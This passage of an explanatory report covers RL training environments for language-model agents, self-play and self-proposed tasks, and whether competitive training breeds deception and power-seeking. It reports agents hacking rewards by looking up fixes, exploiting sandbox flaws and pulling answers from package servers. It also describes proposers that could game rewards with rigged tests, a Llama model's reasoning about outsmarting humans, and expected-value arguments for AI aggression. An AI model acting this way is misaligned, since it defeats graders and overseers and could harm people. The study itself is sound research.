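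Inventing environments also remains difficult. ARC Prize set up a small game studio, tested 414 candidate games on people and put 135 into the benchmark. The designers found that thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it. Companies now buy environments for training language-model agents, and some people expect the agents' abilities to jump once the environments improve. Such a jump is unlikely, according to a post on Redwood Research's blog.

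## Building training environments for language-model agents

Most of the environments that these companies buy imitate things people use at work, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet or a booking website. They look very little like hide-and-seek or XLand. Language models already trained on text learn in them through reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups about the trade in these environments for an article that the research institute Epoch AI published in early 2026.

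### A coding task and a spreadsheet task

Task builders can make a coding task from a bug that programmers have already fixed. If a hotel's booking program used to crash whenever a guest chose 29 February, the project's history still contains the complaint, the fix and the tests the programmers wrote to check it. A task builder can restore the version from just before the fix and ask a model to repair it. Office tasks usually start from a copy of familiar software instead.

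| Part | Coding task | Office task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The project's files just before the fix | A spreadsheet clone with a workbook of raw sales figures |
| Tools | A command line and a text editor | Clicking and typing in the clone |
| Prompt | The complaint about the crash | A request for a table of revenue by region |
| Grader | A program that runs the project's tests | A program that compares the result with a reference table |

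Training on either task then goes through the same steps:

1. The training system starts many copies of the environment, all in the same starting state.
2. In each copy, the model reads the prompt, takes an action, observes the result and continues until it finishes or runs out of time.
3. The grader scores each attempt.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in the better attempts become more probable.

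In the coding task, the tests that failed because of the crash must pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. Without the second condition, the model could stop the crash by deleting the calendar. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses the same two conditions to check whether a task works. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies the original programmers' fix and keeps the environment only if at least one failing test then passes and no passing test fails.

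Many office tasks have no single right answer. For a slide presentation, a data company may build a clone of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write a rubric of what a good presentation should have, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. A language model can then score each attempt against the rubric. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician, Alice Chiao, who bases medical prompts on cases from her career and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

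### Why some tasks teach nothing

A common training method judges each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group. Training makes the choices in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail, and in both cases the model learns nothing from the task.

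Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. With a pass rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, that is about 73 per cent for 64 attempts and 92 per cent for 128. More than a quarter of 64-attempt groups would therefore contain no successes and be wasted, even on a good task.

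A task that nobody passes may be impossible, so some builders ask a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. DeepSeek kept only the synthetic office-type tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes broken tasks but also some of the hardest good ones. A task that the model solves once in 200 attempts on average would fail the check about 61 per cent of the time.

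The average squared advantage in a group is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that pass. AlphaStar's training used the same expression to pick opponents of similar strength. Its value is 0.02 at a pass rate of 2 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.21 at 70 per cent. One interviewee suggested discarding a task at around 70 per cent. By this measure the model can still learn a good deal from such a task, but presumably it would learn more from a harder one. A self-play opponent would have improved along with the model, but a spreadsheet task stays the same, so somebody has to supply a new one.

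### How models fool graders

The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. In the booking task, for example, later versions of the project contain the fix. If the builder leaves them in the repository, the model can look up the answer, pass every test and learn only to look for answers. It may also find the fix on the web. Such training wastes the compute spent on the task, whatever it does to the model's character.

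DeepSeek's more recent report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes more elaborate cases. Some agents exploited newly disclosed security flaws in the software meant to confine them, and obtained answers from servers that distribute software packages. Others deleted essential system files and crashed their own environments. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each copy of the environment can access on the network and the machine, and by counting a crash as a failed attempt.

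It also tries to catch weaknesses before training begins, with a separate agent for each job:

1. One agent chooses a project and decides what the grader should check.
2. Another sets up the environment, tests it and removes anything that could reveal the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads the environment and the attempts, looking for errors, for checks that don't match the prompt, and for ways to cheat.
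5. A repair agent fixes what the inspector found, and the task goes through inspection again.

Reading a model's attempts at a task can reveal cheating that the scores do not show. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". They noted that models had become better at not hacking over the previous year, but that robustness was still a top priority. DeepSeek was seeing frequent attempts at reward hacking as late as September 2026.

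Graders can also misdirect training when the model isn't cheating. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes an environment for drawing a pelican on a bicycle, where the grader rewarded bicycle-like shapes although the model had not learned to draw the bird. Adding a second model to judge the picture did not help, because its scores gave the model being trained too little information to learn from.

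The same article reports that in a project on painting watercolours, the grader gave a zero whenever the software that displayed the picture timed out. This kind of error is harmful when training compares attempts with each other. If 63 of 64 attempts succeed and the last one times out, it gets an advantage of −0.98, and training discourages choices that may have been just as good as the others. The developer fixed this by excluding timed-out attempts from the group.

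### What environments cost

Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complicated programming task occasionally costs $20,000. The software around the tasks is a separate expense. They cite about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complicated as Slack, an office messaging program. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the $300,000 copy would add $1,000 to the price of each. Cheaper copies may be unusable. One laboratory researcher complained of many buggy websites that were useless for training.

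The start-up Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if their price looks small compared with the cost of using them. But if the estimate is even roughly right, saving a few hundred dollars on a task is not worthwhile if the task turns out to be faulty.

A laboratory pays four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. Otherwise the vendor can sell another copy at almost no cost, and ChinaTalk points out that vendors have good reason to sell quickly, because an environment loses value as models improve.

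Maintaining quality is a bigger difficulty than money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage. Somebody has to check that each task works, that the grader rewards the right thing and that contractors haven't had a language model do their work. One founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks kept the company from earning more.

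Nobody has published a reliable total for the market. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even the highest spending this implies would be less than half of the reported $1 billion.

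Later figures mostly cover more than environments. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, relays a report by The Information that Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop large models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Much of their work is judging answers. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds environments, only in July, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. ChinaTalk says that American companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, but the estimate has no separate figure for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

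Even so, the trade is growing. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

### Models that build the tasks

Expert labour is expensive, which gives laboratories a reason to have models build tasks. For office work, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that real material is scarce, because companies keep their documents private and nobody can record human demonstrations for hundreds of occupations.

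DeepSeek had about 85,000 tasks for agents by December 2025.

| Kind of task | Number | How DeepSeek made them |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools, questions written by models |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real repositories and real complaints from GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real tools, existing problems |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Models made both the environments and the prompts |

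The general tasks come from 1,827 environments. Liu and colleagues give the example of a traveller planning a three-day holiday starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant repeated. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants that day must have at least four stars and together cost less than 350 yuan, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding such a plan requires searching a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check one almost instantly.

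An agent builds a task like this as follows:

1. It collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions from the internet and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for looking things up, such as one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It invents a simple task, together with a program that solves it and another that checks solutions. The solving program may only use the tools, so that no task depends on direct access to the database.
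4. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects one program or the other.
5. It makes the task harder, updates both programs and adds tools if necessary.

On a sample of 50 tasks, an experimental DeepSeek model solved 12 per cent at the first attempt, and the best of three rival models solved 62 per cent.

Automatic checks are less reliable when the answer is a written recommendation. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 office tasks covering 612 occupations. In one, the model must compare the long-term cost of several carton suppliers. If the files omit one supplier's freight charge, the model can't make an accurate comparison and may make up a number. To catch such gaps, *WorkFactory* has a model try each task with only the files a solver would see. If something essential is missing, another model adds it (here, a freight charge of 15 cents a carton) without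 doing the comparison, and a further check ensures that the solver still has to do the main work.

Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model solve these tasks and trained smaller models to imitate it, rather than using the tasks for reinforcement learning. This raised one model's rating on a test of professional work from 879 to 1,565. Careful planning and repair of the tasks together accounted for 81 rating points. Switching to a stronger teacher on the same tasks added 235, so these models needed a strong teacher as well as good environments.

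Other laboratories describe similar systems. Moonshot AI wrote in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model learned from real and synthetic environments. The company's announcement on Kimi mentions hundreds of subject areas and thousands of tools, and a secondary summary, *kimi K2*, gives a figure of more than 20,000 tools. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting real bugs from GitHub, creating artificial ones, and using an agent to remove ambiguous tasks and tests that don't match their tasks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a comparable loop that also rejects tests too weak to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), lists many more systems, including one that turned 30,000 software interfaces into environments.

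Automatic construction can be cheap. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chained easy steps into more than 6,000 long computer tasks, at an average cost of 60 cents per recorded attempt. Agents at the time passed 18 per cent of the easiest tasks and 4 per cent of the hardest. The $200 to $2,000 that people charge is not directly comparable, because that price includes a grader and someone to check that it works.

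### A shared interface

An environment built for one laboratory's training system may not run on another's. Meta and the AI platform Hugging Face launched OpenEnv in October 2025 to try to fix this. Their announcement, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (Hugging Face, 2025), defines an agentic environment as everything an agent needs to perform a task "and nothing else".

OpenEnv reduces interaction with an environment to three commands. *Reset* starts an episode, *step* submits an action and returns an observation and a reward, and *state* returns the environment's current state. A robot in a simulated flat goes through the same loop. Guessing a word in the game Wordle and changing an office calendar need different actions and graders, but the training system can run both in the same way.

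The calendar example comes from Turing, a data vendor. In its environment, agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the prompt named the exact calendar to use, and about 40 per cent when it described the calendar in ordinary language. A common interface makes such an environment easy to share, but its developer still has to notice that the wording is what makes the task difficult.

In June 2026 a committee of nine organisations took over OpenEnv, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). The project's documentation, Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, now lists eleven, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Mercor. By October, OpenEnv was joining the Agentic AI Foundation.

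### A different shortage from the one Leibo and Ngo described

Leibo and colleagues hoped that competing agents would relieve the "problem problem". The laboratories know what to train on, although Ngo worried that researchers would not. They want models to fix code, fill in spreadsheets and update customer records, because people already pay for that work, but they lack enough accurate copies of it with graders they can trust.

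These environments also lack most of the features that were supposed to make the original plan work. Usually one model works alone on a problem specified by a person, or by another model following a person's instructions. Some environments include a simulated customer, but the customer does not learn from its own rewards, so it does not become harder to deal with. DeepSeek has begun training models to construct better tasks, but in most of this work the tasks get harder only when someone pays for harder ones.

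### Environments, compute and transfer

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. DeepSeek's experience partly supports them. For its September 2026 model, DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and put nearly all its effort into data and environments, which it credits with "essentially all of the observed gains". This fits the bet's claim that standard algorithms suffice, although DeepSeek's model started from human text and not from a random network. But DeepSeek was comparing environments with new algorithms, not with compute, so its account doesn't rule out compute as another bottleneck. Its report shows scores still rising as training continued, and DeepSeek was running millions of environment copies at once.

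Compute is the larger expense. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026 at around $19 billion, many times what any laboratory is reported to have considered spending on environments. Environments could still be the limit, because a shortage of a cheaper input can hold up the use of a more expensive one. A laboratory that spent $1 billion on tasks at $1,000 each would have a million tasks, and by Mechanize's estimate it would need another $2.4 billion of compute to train on them. It could probably find the money for both, but finding enough people to check a million tasks would be much harder. The limit at present therefore seems to be the supply of good environments rather than of environments in general.

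How long environments remain scarce depends on how well skills transfer between kinds of work. If training on code also improves a model's handling of calendars and invoices, a laboratory could concentrate on whatever is easiest to grade. If it does not, somebody must build environments for every kind of work, and the scarcity will continue. A model trained in thousands of these environments might then have only a collection of separate skills, rather than the general ability the approach was meant to produce.

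Kantrowitz writes that reinforcement learning tends not to generalise well, and a Scale AI manager told him it has "fundamental limitations" in this respect. Scale sells training environments and would sell more if this were true. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, who also sells environments, found that mathematics tasks were easy to make but carried over less well to other abilities.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing whether variety in training tasks matters. They trained a model with reinforcement learning only on their synthetic general tasks, and it improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were not part of its training. An experimental model trained only on code and search showed no such improvement. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the result resembles what happened in XLand, where practice on varied tasks helped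 with new tasks of a similar kind. It is good evidence that variety matters, and it gives laboratories little reason to expect that training on code will teach a model to do other office work.

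## Self-play and self-made tasks for language models

Since 2025, researchers have revived the autocurriculum in two forms to try to avoid continually buying harder tasks. Some have language models play text games against themselves, and others have a model invent problems for a copy of itself to solve.

### Learning from tic-tac-toe and poker

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games: tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. A single model plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

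The two seats are not equal, since whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. The training program therefore keeps a separate running average $b_{g,p}$ of the results for each game $g$ and seat $p$, and judges a result $R$ by how far it departs from that average:

$$A = R - b_{g,p}$$

Training subtracts each player's average score from the result of a game. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

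They then tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games it had won.

| Starting model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
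| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

On the six mathematics benchmarks alone, the smallest model improved from 32.4 to 42.9 without training on any mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that it carried over habits of reasoning from the games. For example, a poker player may list what happens if it folds and what happens if it calls, and going through cases also helps with many equations. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions they examined. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78 per cent of the games but 28 per cent of the solutions. Another language model made these counts, and they do not show that the habits caused the higher scores.

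Self-play, in which the opponent also improves, led to larger benchmark gains than training against a fixed Gemini model. The model trained against Gemini gained less even though it went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent. The self-play model kept winning 50 to 52 per cent of games against its own recent versions, but its results on outside tests improved.

### Propose, verify, solve, reward

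People still chose the three games in SPIRAL. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the model write its own problems, all of them about short Python programs. The same model acts as proposer and solver:

1. **Propose.** The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one. It might write a program that removes the largest number from a list and doubles the sum of the rest, with the input 3, 1, 4.
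2. **Verify.** A Python interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs. Here it returns 8 both times, so 8 becomes the correct answer.
3. **Solve.** The model tries the problem several times. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. **Reward.** The interpreter checks the answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct one, the proposer earns an amount that depends on how often the solver succeeded, and training updates the model on both jobs.

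If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid problem is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, it works out like this:

| Attempts that succeed | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

A problem solved once in eight attempts pays best, but aiming for such problems is risky, because many of them will go unsolved and pay nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer can expect to earn

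$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The proposer's expected reward is 0.07 when the solver's chance of solving a problem, $p$, is 1 per cent, and 0.50 when $p$ is 50 per cent. It peaks at 0.65 when $p$ is about 26 per cent, so the proposer earns the most from problems that the solver gets right about one time in four. Once the solver learns to handle these problems, the reward for them falls and the proposer has to find harder ones.

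Zhao and colleagues' best-known result comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, whose average over coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of its size trained on problems selected by people scored 48.6, but it had started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B and used 57,000 selected problems. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 when it started from the same general version. Among other models that started from the coding version, the best reached 44.3. Training on self-made problems can therefore work as well as training on selected ones, but which works better depends on the starting model.

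Zhao and colleagues also report worrying reasoning by a Llama model trained this way, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such passages are not enough to show whether the aim came from self-play or from the model's earlier training text.

### Breaking and repairing real software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a proposer needs real material. In their thought experiment, someone who could learn only from a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python but would never discover what real software projects contain. Their team, mostly at Meta, gave the proposer existing software projects to damage.

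The proposer explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It then deletes some of the code or undoes an old improvement, and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. A program confirms that the original tests passed before the change and that some of them now fail. It also restores each changed file in turn to check that each one contributes to the failures. The solver receives the damaged project and the test code that the proposer removed, which shows what the repair must achieve. The project's history is gone, so the solver cannot look up the original code. If a repair fails, the half-repaired project can become a new problem.

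The proposer loses 1 point for an invalid bug and 0.8 for one that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise its reward is $1-1.8s$, where $s$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. Wei and colleagues calculate that with eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20 per cent of the time.

Self-play training started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than the same model trained on descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. This comparison is fairer than the one in *Absolute Zero*, because both models had the same starting point, projects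 and training settings. The self-play model's skill also carried over to the benchmarks' ordinary-language descriptions of issues, which it had not practised on.

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty mattered very little. A fixed reward for any valid bug produced solvers almost as good as those trained with the difficulty-based reward. In *Absolute Zero*, not training the proposer lowered the score by only 1.4 points. But training the solver on stored bugs from earlier runs worked less well than letting the model keep inventing new ones. Wei and colleagues explain that the proposer and solver are one model, so the bugs change as the model learns even if nothing rewards the proposer for adjusting their difficulty.

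### What pretraining may have supplied

AlphaZero began with random parameters and learned Go entirely from its own games. These language models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and self-play may mostly have taught them to make better use of it.

The SPIRAL results give this suspicion some support. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, a gain of 9.4 points, compared with 10.5 from training on all three games. A three-card game is unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. The Llama and DeepSeek models, which had already had further training, gained the least, at 2.0 and 1.4 points. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base also won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player that moved at random, so some of its early progress was probably in giving usable answers.

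*Absolute Zero* shows a similar pattern. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model scored 46.7, almost the same as the general version after self-play. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a good sign for larger models, but one would also expect it if self-play draws on knowledge that larger models have more of.

Self-play that only draws out a model's existing knowledge would still be useful, but it would not provide the endless growth that its advocates bet on. The best evidence that self-play can go further comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used 3,323 problems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of them unsolved. When the model also practised on easier problems it had made itself, it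 solved almost 10 per cent of those 1,346. The self-play model had twice as many attempts, 8 million against 4 million, but a curve fitted to the results predicts that ordinary training would level off about 7 points lower.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model, but this result needs more caution. The smaller model had trained on those problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, while the larger model made four.

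### When the proposer stops helping

A proposer can earn its full reward while the solver learns nothing, whereas a Go player can win only by playing better than its opponent. Wei and colleagues describe how a clever proposer might do this. It could write a test that fails at random, with the solver's pass rate set to whatever earns the proposer the most reward. If the rules forbid randomness, it could make the result depend on the text of the solver's code in a way that looks random. It could also keep to one narrow subject, such as multiplication, and use longer numbers whenever the solver improves.

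These strategies are theoretical, but Wei and colleagues take them seriously enough to recommend limited self-play. They want the proposer to stay close to its original instructions and keep working from varied, real material. They advise against letting proposers exploit the rules of their game as fully as they can, which is how AlphaZero became strong.

Bailey and colleagues observed a milder form of the problem in practice. Their proposer receives an unsolved problem and writes an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the new problem is, and the proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. Without the Guide, more than 80 per cent of the new problems eventually ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original ones. The new problems' conclusions also became almost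 ten times as long. The solver could prove many of these problems, so it and the proposer kept earning rewards, but practising on them helped less with the original problems.

The Guide raised the predicted final success rate from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent, a small gain given that the prediction can vary by about 1.1 points. Also removing the unsolved problems from the proposer's instructions left the solver no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The direction from human mathematics therefore mattered more than the model's judgement of quality.

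Freezing the proposer prevents it from drifting. According to Bailey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model to write its problems, but in their own experiment, the solver soon mastered every problem a frozen proposer could produce. The solver can also make self-play break down. Under one common training method, its answers became nearly identical, so it solved most problems either every time or never, and the proposer received no reward for them.

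Another remedy is to limit repetition directly. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes training on optimisation problems with a cap on how many stored problems may share the same family, number of variables, number of constraints, and direction (maximise or minimise). This limits near-copies, but a proposer could presumably get round it by adding one variable at a time, like the proposer that keeps lengthening its multiplications.

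### Dependence on an outside checker

The interpreter in *Absolute Zero* both filters the problems and marks the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two jobs. Its solver predicted the output of Python programs, and the untrained model was right 14 per cent of the time. In some runs, the interpreter marked the solver's answers. In others, an answer earned more reward when more of the solver's other answers matched it.

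| Filter on problems | Reward for answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | 71% |
| On | Agreement | 67% |
| Off | Interpreter | Below 1% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% |

The filter on the proposer's programs mattered more than how the solver's answers were marked. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed a number, so even the interpreter's answer was not a reliable standard. With agreement as the reward, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always have one definite output, solvers marked by the interpreter no longer collapsed without the filter, but they hardly improved.

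A filter that wrongly accepts even a small share of bad problems can do damage that is hard to notice. When the filter let through 5 per cent of the problems it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its actual accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test scores did not fall until the share was much larger. Even with a perfect filter, learning plateaued because the proposer could generate only a limited number of new problems.

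A program can check answers in games, Python programming, software testing and Lean proofs, but business recommendations have no such automatic check. Bailey and colleagues hope to extend self-play to fields without one, for example by having a world model like Genie generate a setting and a vision model judge the result. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly. But in Pu and colleagues' experiment, a solver could most easily earn a high reward without being right when the problem was ambiguous, and a proposer working with a fallible judge could generate many such problems.

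## Would competitive training select for deception, aggression and power-seeking?

A model that writes ambiguous problems because they earn reward is exploiting its judge, which is a behaviour in a particular situation. A drive persists across situations, so an agent with a drive to deceive would mislead anyone who got in the way of its goal. It matters whether competitive training produces drives as well as behaviours, because the bet included the claim that the resulting agents would pursue their own goals.

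### The selection argument

The worry that competition breeds dangerous agents combines four claims:

1. Competition rewards success relative to rivals.
2. Taking resources, misleading rivals and disabling them often raise relative success.
3. Training turns these behaviours into lasting drives, and not just habits that belong to one game.
4. The drives carry over to the agent's dealings with people.

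The claim about relative success describes how researchers score zero-sum games. In Dota 2, for example, an agent gained whenever its opponents lost.

The claim about taking resources comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies. He later wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that if others have resources, such systems will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

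In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo suggests that agents trained against each other in a small domain might develop a goal of outcompeting each other, and that this goal might persist when they operate at a very large scale. He offers this as one possibility among several.

### When it pays to remove a rival

Imagine two agents in a simulated orchard that grows 0.1 apples per time step. They share the crop equally, so each gets 0.05. Either agent can fire a beam that removes the other for 25 steps, but aiming takes three steps, during which it gathers nothing. While the rival is away, the attacker gets the whole crop. Its net gain is

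$$25 \times (0.10 - 0.05) - 3 \times 0.05 = 1.25 - 0.15 = 1.10$$

apples. If the orchard grows more than both agents can pick, removing the rival gains nothing and the attacker still loses the time it spent aiming. DeepMind's Gathering experiment used a game with this structure.

Abundance removes the incentive to attack only if each agent's reward is its own harvest. If the designer instead rewards relative success, aggression can improve an agent's score even when nothing is scarce. Suppose that each agent can pick 0.5 apples a step and that its reward is its harvest minus its rival's. An attacker gives up 1.5 apples while aiming, but the rival loses 12.5 while it is out of the game, so the attack raises the attacker's score by 11.

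Competitive training can reward deception in the same way, so a policy can learn to bluff from wins and losses alone. For example, a poker player with a worthless hand might bet 1 chip to win the 2 on the table. If the opponent folds with probability $f$, the bluff earns $2f-(1-f)$ chips on average, which is positive whenever the opponent folds more than a third of the time.

However, rivals can retaliate. If the agent removed from the orchard always removes its attacker when it returns, the attacker loses 25 steps of gathering, or 1.25 apples, and ends up 0.15 apples worse off than if it had not attacked. Where many agents meet repeatedly and recognise one another, a reputation for attacking can also put an agent at a disadvantage.

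Competition can also reward alliances, since two weak agents may be able to beat a strong one. In Capture the Flag and Dota 2, agents had to help their teammates in order to win. A two-player zero-sum game can't reward cooperation, because anything that helps one player hurts the other. The argument that competition selects for aggression is therefore strongest for games like Go and StarCraft, and weaker for the richer social worlds that Leibo and colleagues had in mind. Ngo himself says the overall effect of many agents interacting is very hard to predict, and points out that in humans it led to altruism.

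Shulman (2010) applies similar reasoning to conflict between AI systems and humanity. He argues that the likelihood of aggression depends on how the expected value of cooperating compares with that of fighting, including the chance of failure. If $p$ is the chance of winning, and $S$, $F$ and $C$ are the values of success, failure and cooperation, fighting pays when

$$pS + (1-p)F > C$$

If winning a fight is worth 10, losing 0 and peace 6, an agent should fight only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. Below that point, an agent that only calculates expected value would keep the peace, but one with a drive to dominate might attack anyway. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about lasting drives.

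### Gold in Dota 2 and ramps in hide-and-seek

OpenAI Five gathered gold in Dota 2, and the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game took ramps away from the seekers. Both behaviours look like attempts to control resources, but they arose in different ways.

OpenAI rewarded its Dota agent directly for gold, so this behaviour is weak evidence about the effects of competition. The hiders received no reward for handling objects, but they learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them because the seekers had begun to use them. This is good evidence that competition can teach agents to deny resources to rivals even when they aren't directly rewarded for it.

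The hiders may have learned only that locking ramps during the preparation phase of this game led to more reward, so their behavior is not yet evidence of a general drive to deprive rivals of tools. Researchers could test this by removing the lock command and watching what the agents do without further training. Agents with such a drive might block off the ramps with boxes, while agents with only a habit might keep dragging the ramps to the edge, where the seekers could fetch them.

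The hide-and-seek agents showed no such flexibility in the transfer tests, where their earlier training helped them little. The tests measured skills, not motives, but agents that could not reuse a skill for a slightly different purpose seem unlikely to have acquired a general aim that the skill served.

The same caution applies to deception. A simulated striker that leans left and kicks right may have learned only that this sequence of movements scores goals, without representing what the goalkeeper believes. A disposition to deceive would also have to appear in other settings, such as when the agent reports its results to its designers.

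### Training without death or offspring

Most of the agents in these experiments neither died nor reproduced, so natural selection, which people often use to explain human aggression, did not shape them. When a self-play agent loses, gradient descent adjusts its network's parameters in small steps to make the losing moves less probable, and the same network plays the next game.

The analogy between evolution and competitive training is weaker for self-preservation. Animals that avoided death left more offspring, so evolution favoured self-preservation in general. Training a network to play a game favours keeping its character alive if dying reduces the reward, as it did in Dota 2. But the network's moves normally have no influence on whether engineers delete it, so training does not select for avoiding deletion. Population-based training is closer to natural selection because it replaces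 worse agents with copies of better ones, but it also selects them by their results in the game.

Agents can learn aggression or deception within the game even if none of them die, because gradient descent strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview by Daniel Filan, Ngo described gradient descent as having properties of both evolution and learning in the brain.

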